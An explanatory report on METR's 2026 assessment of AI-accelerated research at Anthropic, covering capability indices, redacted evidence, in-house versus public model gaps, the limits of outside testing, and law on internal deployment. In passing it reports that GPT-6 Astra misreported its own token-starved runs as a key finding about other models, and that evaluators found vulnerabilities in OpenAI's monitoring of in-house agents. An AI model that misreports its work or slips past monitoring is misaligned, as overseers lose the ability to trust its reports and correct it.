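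None of these company figures separates AI's effect on the pace of research from the effects of more chips and more staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempted to estimate this effect from inside the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

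## What evaluators found when given inside access

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published their assessment on November 5. It is also the best evidence of how far Anthropic's in-house models are ahead of its public ones, because it includes a chart that compares both by their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Several disputes about the results depend on what a point on that index means.

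### How AECI works

The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models released years apart. A single benchmark can't do this, because old models fail nearly all of a hard test and new models pass nearly all of an easy one. The index links tests through the models that took several of them. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and predicts that

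score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A program then finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores together.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 0.1, a model five points better should score 62%. On an easier benchmark where the first model scores 95%, the better one should score only 97%, a difference that is hard to tell from chance. The index therefore becomes less reliable as models approach 100%, which METR found was increasingly happening on Anthropic's benchmarks.

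The formula does not fix the size of a point. Doubling every *C* and *D* and halving every *a* would give the same predictions, so whoever runs the index has to choose a scale. Epoch AI sets the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It puts the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 134.3, with an uncertainty range of 129.9 to 138.7, so the uncertainty about one model can be as large as the improvement from one version to the next.

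Anthropic fits AECI to its own collection of test results, most of them private. A model that has improved mainly at long programming tasks will gain more points on an index with many such tests, so a five-point lead on AECI is not the same as a five-point lead on ECI. Subtracting one model's ECI score from another's AECI score also doesn't give the gap between them. The same applies to a third version, OpenAI's OpenAI ECI.

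Converting between the scales has produced confusing results. According to Todd, who writes a newsletter on AI, Mythos Preview looked like about six months of progress in 2.2 months on AECI, but another chart seemed to show it on trend on ECI, the ordinary index. A reader replied that both charts used the same AECI scores. The second chart, by Ramez Naam, had converted them to ECI to show Anthropic's models beside those of OpenAI and Google. If the reader was right, the charts disagreed because of the conversion, and the second was not independent evidence against a jump.

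### The terms of METR's access

METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

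Anthropic offered METR access that METR called unprecedented. It included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, scores for in-house models, and forecasts for a future model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter post about recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), quotes METR's list of what was offered.

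Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores instead of testing the models itself. METR could question the researchers who understood those scores, which outsiders normally can't do.

Anthropic could also decline individual requests, and midway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on the matter. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

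In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic also said that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR still depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies give it access again.

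### Twice the earlier pace

In METR's main analysis, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

The choice of method adds more uncertainty. METR also fitted the index with different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most versions fitted the data about equally well. Test results alone are not enough to determine whether a step from very hard tasks to even harder ones is as big as a step between easy tasks. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the main analysis assumes, recent models have improved less than their scores suggest.

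When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny describes two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep. In that case, 1.4 is probably closer to the truth. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Competitors' scores would then be a poor guide to real ability, and including them would make the estimate for Anthropic less accurate.

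Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the earlier period. They drew on evidence beyond AECI, and said that a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not surprise them. AP (2026) reported the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's claim covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and an answer that someone can check. METR was uncertain how far the gains extend to broader work. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude's weakest area of research was choosing what to study.

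METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace did double and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI made progress about 1.67 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). If the pace instead rose to 1.3 or 3 times the old one, the same share would mean AI made progress about 1.2 or 2.1 times as fast.

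Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which staff estimated, on average, that the best in-house model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

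There is also evidence that progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress, and the best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new training method can therefore also change the slope of a capability index, which makes it harder to tell how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from AI assistance.

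METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it soon could.

### How in-house models change the trend

There are two simple explanations for why Mythos Preview was so much better than Anthropic's earlier models. Anthropic may have made a one-time jump, perhaps by training a larger model, and then returned to its old pace. Or it may have started improving its models faster and kept doing so. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone were compatible with the first explanation, but that the newer in-house models on METR's chart rule it out.

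The two explanations soon lead to different predictions. The newer trend on METR's chart rises by 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of comments by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. If that is 1.9 times the older slope, the older trend rose by about 15 points a year. In the seven months after Mythos Preview, the old pace would have added about 9 points and the new pace about 17. In-house models show sooner which pace is holding, because they appear on the chart before the public gets anything as good.

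The estimated acceleration was about 1.7 in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, and adding the latest in-house models raised it to about 1.9. Epoch AI had already found acceleration in public data, so Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, goes too far in arguing that it is visible only if one counts in-house models. Those models are mainly evidence that Anthropic's recent progress was not just one jump.

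However, a jump and a faster pace could both be real. When dprkay redrew the chart with a jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope after it, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. It was 1.69 times the old one when dprkay started it ten weeks later, to allow time for the model to affect Anthropic's research. dprkay doubted that there had been no jump, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Claude Opus 4.7. dprkay guessed that the pace had been about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and had only recently reached double.

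METR's confidence about training compute does not clearly rule this out. As dprkay points out, METR may have meant only that computing power did not start growing faster, and faster growth would explain a change in slope but not a single jump. dprkay also suggests that the straight lines might be an accident caused by noisy scores or by benchmark designers reacting to each new generation of models.

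Part of the steeper trend may also come from how METR dated the models. It dated each in-house snapshot to when most Anthropic employees could use it, which can be weeks or months before a comparable public release. Moving the last point on an eleven-month trend line two months earlier makes the line about 22% steeper (11 ÷ 9), which is more than the 12% increase from 1.7 to 1.9. Staff access dates are right for measuring the company's own progress, but a comparison with the past is fair only if the older models are dated the same way.

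### A gap of about five points

In *If it's not safe for the public*, a LessWrong post that argues for limiting companies' research to public models, Brinton used METR's chart to estimate how far in-house models were ahead of public ones on each day from late February to late September 2026. The period begins with the early version of Mythos Preview and ends with an in-house model that METR calls Model 4. On average, the in-house models were about 5 AECI points ahead. The average is 5.4 after adjusting for a period when Fable was rolled back, and 4.5 in another version of the calculation.

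Dividing the gap by a yearly slope converts it into months of progress:

months = 12 × gap ÷ slope.

| Slope, in AECI points a year | 4.5 points | 5 points | 5.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 (METR's newer trend) | 1.9 months | 2.1 months | 2.2 months |
| 15.3 (29 ÷ 1.9, the older trend) | 3.5 months | 3.9 months | 4.2 months |

The result does not depend much on the exact slope. If the older trend was 13.6 points a year, a pace 1.9 times as fast would be 25.8 points a year, a little below the 29 on METR's chart. Five points would then be 4.4 months of progress at the older pace and 2.3 months at the faster one.

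The newer slope gives a better estimate of how long the public had to wait, because public models were also improving quickly. An average lead of about two months is shorter than the 105 days between staff getting Mythos Preview and the public getting Fable 5, but longer than the one-month minimum for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The gap also varied over time. dprkay noticed that two in-house models, Model 2 and Model 3 Early, had the same dates on the chart as public models and differed from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. At the newer slope, that is about three weeks of progress.

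The scores and the chart come from one company over seven months, and because the scores are uncertain, the gap is too. Restrictions on a public model, such as Fable 5's on cybersecurity, can also make the practical difference larger.

Brinton's figure roughly measures release lag. The in-house models on the chart seem to be general-purpose, since dprkay takes Model 2 and Model 3 Early to be different snapshots of public models and assumes that Model 4 belongs to the Mythos family. Not all of them have a release lag in the strict sense. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has no plans to release a model it calls Model 2, apparently the one on the chart, and Mythos Preview never went on general sale either. But when a public successor reaches the same score, the gap on the chart closes just as it would if Anthropic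 had released the original.

A gap caused by specialisation might not appear on the chart. Google's GfG was slightly better than ordinary Gemini at fixing public software but worse at expert-level questions, so an index that combined the two could put it level with Gemini or below. Yet Google's developers kept more of the code GfG wrote. A model like Birch might also score no higher than the public model on AECI and still be much more useful to staff. Five points is therefore an estimate of the general models' lead, not an upper limit on the advantage from specialised ones.

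AECI also does not measure how much computing power staff can use on a task. Wildeford suggests that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much as ordinary users do. The median OpenAI researcher's $2,400 a day is 10,000 times 24 cents, so the ratio is plausible if the ordinary user is a casual subscriber, but not if it is a company that uses AI heavily.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment without METR's agreement. METR could say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed the evidence it had seen but could not describe publicly, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

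These are what an outsider would most need to check the claim about AI's share. An estimate of algorithmic progress would help separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the analysis of bottlenecks is redacted, so readers cannot examine that finding. The published version gives one researcher's preferred explanation for the acceleration only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

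Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, since METR based its conclusions on more than AECI. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. The full version would let outsiders check the conclusions but might not make them more certain.

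Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. Members of the British parliament also asked about the redactions. In a December 4 letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined to provide the full version or the missing information, and called the redactions a trade-off that the company was still assessing (White, 2026).

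The reason is credible, since a competitor could learn a good deal from figures on which training methods had produced the gains, and those figures are just as sensitive when a legislator asks for them. But Anthropic was also deciding which evidence about its own work the public could see. Summaries or ranges might have protected the methods while revealing more about the size of each effect. This would not always have worked, because METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

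METR had met fewer restrictions earlier in the year, when it studied a less commercially sensitive question. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside AI companies, which covered February 16 to March 16. METR stated that none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks inside OpenAI examining the system that monitors its in-house agents, and Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

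### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Inside access also let METR compare what Anthropic published with what it wrote privately. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

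According to Brinsa, METR used the private report's numbers to calculate the speedup suggested by one leading indicator, and got 1.97. The public statement was consistent with this because 1.97 is less than two, and Anthropic had a reason for favoring a lower number. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below two, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Someone who read only the public statement might have guessed 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

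The 1.97 is different from the 1.9 in METR's analysis of AECI. The AECI figure compares how fast Anthropic's models improved in two periods, whatever the cause, while the public statement was about AI's effect on research. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, its effect is about 1.67, so Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast as before even if AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research.

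METR had already found weaknesses in the evidence for Anthropic's February risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on what the report presented. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

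By August, the question was whether Anthropic was so close to its own warning level that the difference between "less than two" and "about two" mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on July 15 were low. But METR thinks those models may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further after reading the assessment alongside Anthropic's safety policy. She wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

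## What public benchmarks and pre-release tests can show

Outsiders seldom get to question a developer's researchers or read its internal records, as METR did at Anthropic. They mostly judge models by public benchmarks, or by tests they run with the developer's permission shortly before a release. These tests compare general models fairly well, and one covered Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it. But they are a poor way to find out whether a developer has specialised a model for its own work.

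### Why outside tests miss specialisation

A tester can test only the version that the developer provides. If outsiders tested the hypothetical model Alder before its release, they would learn nothing about Birch, the company's staff-only version. METR regularly updates *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but it publishes a model's result only once the model is public. A model's restrictions can also limit what a tester can measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design AI experiments, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks. A staff version with looser restrictions might have attempted it.

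Even a tester with a copy of Birch could see little of its advantage without the company's code and tools. METR makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to people and AI systems that have never seen the project. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer, who would be slower than someone familiar with the code. Birch's training makes it more like an experienced employee, but that experience is of little use on self-contained tasks.

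Standard coding benchmarks also leave out much of the work that companies do. Kini and colleagues point out that HumanEval and similar tests mainly involve writing new, self-contained algorithms, whereas most engineering in large companies is maintaining and changing existing systems. Engineers restructure code on a large scale, make it more efficient, and work out what old programs do. A model could get much better at these tasks without getting better at writing short programs.

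A model's benchmark score can depend as much on the harness as on the model itself. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a particularly powerful one, according to Fortune (2026). METR tries to deal with this by choosing a harness for each model and adjusting it on a small set of practice tasks. It could not easily do the same for Birch, which has learned to use tools that exist only inside the company.

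Outside testers also have less computing power than developers. METR limits the tokens and time for each attempt and relies partly on tokens that AI companies provide. A developer can use far more computing power on a task it cares about, so a test with a modest amount may understate what the developer's staff can do with a model.

Finally, outside testers often have only days with a model before its release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects published figures on how long they had. The table gives some of them.

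| Model | Released | Tester | Reported testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These cases may not be typical, because many companies do not disclose testing times. miclchen also compiled the list with an AI model and only spot-checked it. But the short periods did affect testing. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations.

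Even an existing test can take more than a week to run. METR measures a model with about 1,000 runs, which in theory takes a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment fails, tasks need fixing, and people have to check whether the model cheated. If a company retrained Birch every week, it would have replaced the tested version by the time METR had a result.

### Forty benchmarks and an unchanged average

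A model can be much better at a company's own work without scoring higher on average on public benchmarks. In an invented example, the models Alder and Birch both average 70% across forty public benchmarks, none of which resembles the company's work. On 200 tasks from the company's own engineering, Alder succeeds at 30% and Birch at 60%.

Now suppose that one of the forty benchmarks consists entirely of tasks like the company's. Alder scores 30% on it and Birch 60%, and they still tie on the other 39. Birch's average rises by

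gain on overlapping tasks × share of the benchmark that overlaps ÷ number of benchmarks,

which is 30 × 1 ÷ 40, or 0.75 percentage points. If only a quarter of that benchmark resembles the company's work, the average rises by less than 0.2 points.

| Test | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own tasks | 30% | 60% |
| Public average, no overlap | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Public average, one benchmark overlaps by a quarter | 70.0% | 70.2% |
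| Public average, one benchmark overlaps completely | 70.0% | 70.8% |
| The same, but Birch loses one point on each of the other 39 | 70.0% | 69.8% |

If each benchmark has 200 tasks and the models' results are independent, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the two averages by about 0.7 points, so a rise of 0.75 points is weak evidence of a real improvement. If tuning had also lowered Birch's score by one point on each of the other benchmarks, Birch's average would have been slightly lower than Alder's.

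An outsider who looked at the benchmarks one by one would do better. A 30-point gain on a 200-task benchmark is far too large to be chance, although they might suspect that the company had trained Birch for that benchmark. If the overlap were only a quarter, the gain would be 7.5 points, and about two of the other 39 benchmarks would rise that much by chance, so the outsider would need to know in advance which benchmark resembled the company's work.

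Kini and colleagues report 13 results for Google's GfG on benchmarks unrelated to the company's code. On average, GfG scored 99.6% as high as ordinary Gemini, but Google's developers could tell the two models apart in daily use.

### METR's test of Mythos Preview

In March 2026 METR measured the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need.

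For most of its tasks, METR finds the human time by paying skilled people to do them. It runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the model's horizon is *h* hours, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

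METR estimated that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an uncertainty interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. If *b* is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete 80% of four-hour tasks, and one with a 55-hour horizon should complete 93%. Telling those rates apart requires many four-hour tasks. Much longer tasks would separate the models better, but METR has too few, and it warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

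*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, had estimated the model's time horizon at 87 hours by extrapolating from about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate may well be too high, since it is above METR's whole interval, but METR's test is unreliable above 16 hours and so cannot confirm this. The interval includes 12 hours, so METR's result alone does not clearly show that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6.

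The test is too coarse to measure an ordinary release lag. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The interval for Mythos Preview spans about 19 months of progress at that seven-month rate, and would still span about 11 months if the horizon doubled every four months. Anthropic's in-house models had an average lead of about two months, which would lengthen the horizon by 22% at the slower rate and 41% at the faster one.

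Direct comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. But METR (2026) wrote in a January note on the method's limits that it made little sense to care whether a model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

A time horizon also combines very different abilities. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a company trained the model to do the tasks it used to fail, but the model lost the ability to do an equal number of others, its horizon would hardly change. Differences between fields are even larger. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

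The test was still valuable because METR had access to an in-house model weeks before the announcement and independently found that it was near the limit of what a demanding set of tasks could measure. METR added the result to its public page on May 8, 73 days after Anthropic's staff first got the model. But this was a general model that Anthropic had chosen to announce, and neither would be true of Birch.

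### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on the work of its own staff. In the first round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). It graded the results against the requirements it sets for employees, and a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to AI. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

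*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) argues that a 65% score is still a failed task, because somebody has to find and fix the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Its score on a coding benchmark would not reveal this kind of error.

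An overall index can miss large differences in how well models do a particular organisation's work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but in the November round, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Astra averaged 65% on Epoch AI's own work, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Both leading models are public, and Epoch AI had not tuned either. A tuned model and its parent could therefore also differ this much on one organisation's work despite having similar index scores.

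Outsiders can get some of this detail by splitting the index by subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164. But even a software score combines many kinds of programming, none of which involves a particular developer's code.

Epoch AI could run its test because it owned the work and knew what a good result looked like. The tasks in the test are a reasonable guide to research and analysis at a small organisation, but not to repairing a training cluster. The average is a poor measure of progress over time. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the average could stay the same while AI takes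 over more of the work.

### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

*TasteVal* comes closer to testing AI research itself. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure how well a model designs experiments and learns from the results, separately from how well it writes code. The model under test describes each experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. The first model then chooses what to try next, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of computing on the chip or 120 hours have passed.

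They recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. A model's compute multiplier is

computing the expert needed ÷ computing the model needed

to reach the same score. If an expert took 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

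This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that Claude is much weaker at choosing what to do next than at carrying out experiments. The tasks may explain the difference. *TasteVal* gives the model a problem and a clear score to improve, whereas a researcher at a developer also has to decide which problem is worth the computing power. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

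The choice of measure also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

A developer could use this design to compare a staff-only model with a public one, since both would have the same coding assistant and chip. Jaffe and Sherburn tested only released models, and they deliberately chose problems for which solutions to similar problems would not carry over easily. That choice would hide one likely advantage of a specialised model. A model trained on a company's failed experiments might know which ideas to avoid on the next version of the same training system, but that knowledge would not help it with these problems.

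*TasteVal* gives some evidence about the effect of computing budgets. Jaffe and Sherburn made a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as Opus 5.0 at its ordinary maximum setting and cost 53% more. The interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. If the estimate is right, the gain is worth 1.4 months of progress on the trend since December, and staff who let a public model think for longer could match a good part of the two-month lead that Anthropic's in-house models had on average.

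### Could outsiders build a substitute?

Outsiders can imitate some features of in-house work. Artificial Analysis built a test called AA-Briefcase from four invented projects, each lasting several weeks, with thousands of files and 91 tasks in total. The files include workplace messages, emails and meeting transcripts, and a model has to find what matters in them. The company says it keeps the four scored projects private and publishes a fifth as an example. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model at the time, Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

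AA-Briefcase imitates office work much better than a set of short questions does. But each task is a separate run, so the model cannot use its earlier answers. More importantly, every model is new to these projects, whereas Birch has trained on its employer's projects. The benchmark can therefore measure how well a model works with an unfamiliar company's files, but not how much it would improve by training on them.

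Other benchmarks of paid work resemble real work less closely. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three. They expected progress on them to go along with practical usefulness, but found the tasks so well-defined and self-contained that high scores would not show that AI could do a whole job.

A broader set of tasks would help track the automation of AI research. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, Ho (2026) proposes a list of more than sixty tasks, modelled on a US government database of occupations. The list could show which parts of the work have no benchmark, but outsiders would still have to guess how developers do each task, which tools they use and what counts as a good result.

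Outsiders could also tune an open model on another organisation's private code and test it there, as researchers at Tencent and IBM have done. This is the best way to study specialisation without a developer's help. With enough such studies, they could estimate how much a company like Birch's owner might gain. They still could not tell whether a particular developer had such a model or how good it was, because that would depend on the developer's data and methods.

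### What developers' private benchmarks add and hide

A developer can write tests based on its own work and run them on any version of a model, with the model's real tools and as much computing power as staff would use. If it keeps the tasks secret, other companies cannot train on them. It can also use longer tasks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview three AI research tasks that would each take an expert more than 40 hours, and that the model completed two. METR's public test could not reliably measure performance on tasks that long.

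However, three tasks are very few, and a model that succeeds at such tasks only 30% of the time would still complete at least two out of three about 22% of the time. Outsiders also can't judge whether the tasks were typical, how strictly Anthropic graded them, or whether the model had trained on similar ones. The same problem affects AECI, which depends mostly on private tests.

Even if a company keeps its test secret, it can still train its own model on the answers. If it makes test tasks from old code changes and also tunes Birch on its code history, the answers may be in Birch's training data. The company would need to test Birch on changes its engineers made after the training data was collected, and outsiders would need some way to confirm the dates.

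Automatic grading can mislead the developer too. OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI to judge some of their agents' work, and Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Kini and colleagues describe how Google graded GfG during training, using tests drawn from logs of real work, including code migrations, build repairs and questions about code. Google compared the model's answers with what its engineers had done, used an AI judge to assess the answers, and ran the code where it could. But tests that ran the code often failed to reflect how satisfied software developers were, so Google also tracked how much of the model's code they accepted.

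Private benchmarks can understate a model's specialisation as well as exaggerate it. GfG had only a small lead on Google's internal benchmarks but did much better in the experiment with Google's own developers. Outsiders cannot run that experiment, and an AI developer that has run one does not have to publish the results.

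## What laws and company safety frameworks require for in-house models

Outsiders who cannot test an in-house model depend on what its developer tells them. As of December 2026, a California law that deals with in-house use is in force, a similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and EU rules probably cover some in-house models. Most duties to publish information begin only when a developer gives a model to someone else. For in-house use, developers mainly have to give officials confidential summaries.

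### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared these laws and a proposed US federal law as they stood in January 2026, and found three gaps:

- It is often unclear whether a rule applies to in-house use at all.
- The rules call for assessments at set moments or after large changes, but a company can change an in-house model a little every day.
- Regulators cannot find out for themselves which in-house models exist, what they can do or how staff use them.

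The paper traces all three to product safety law, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that the danger comes from customers' use.

Whether a rule applies often depends on the word "deploy". In their 2025 legal review for Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues found that the word could already cover internal use in many texts. Most people would say a company has deployed a model if thousands of its engineers use it every day. But the main American texts define the word in ways that exclude internal use. California and New York define deploying a model as making it available to a third party. The federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defines it as giving access outside the developer's custody.

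The federal bill would require developers of in-house models to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request, but the department could not request these for a model it did not know about. The bill's ban on deploying noncompliant models would not affect models used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper think a company could use a highly capable in-house model in breach of the bill for years, with little chance of discovery unless an employee reported it.

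### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main requirements apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

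A fine-tuned version can count as a frontier model even if the tuning took little computing power. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy from an archive of AI policy documents, a model's computing total includes both the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If a company used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a public model and another 2 × 10²⁴ to tune it, the tuned version's total is 3.02 × 10²⁶, well over the 10²⁶ threshold. A tuned version can also be a frontier model when the original model is not. If the original took 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold, the same tuning would bring the total to 1.01 × 10²⁶.

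The law covers only models designed for generality and adaptable to many tasks, so a company might argue that a model tuned on its own code is too specialised to be covered. That argument would be hard to make for a model like Google's GfG, which kept most of Gemini's general ability.

Developers do not have to tell the public about a tuned version of a model that only their staff use. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report gives the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Since deploying means giving a model to a third party, in-house use does not trigger the report. Giving the model to an outsider mainly to develop or evaluate it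 does not trigger the report either, so a company could let METR test a staff-only model without having to publish one.

SB 53 was already in force during the six weeks when only Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview, but it did not require a transparency report until selected partners got the model.

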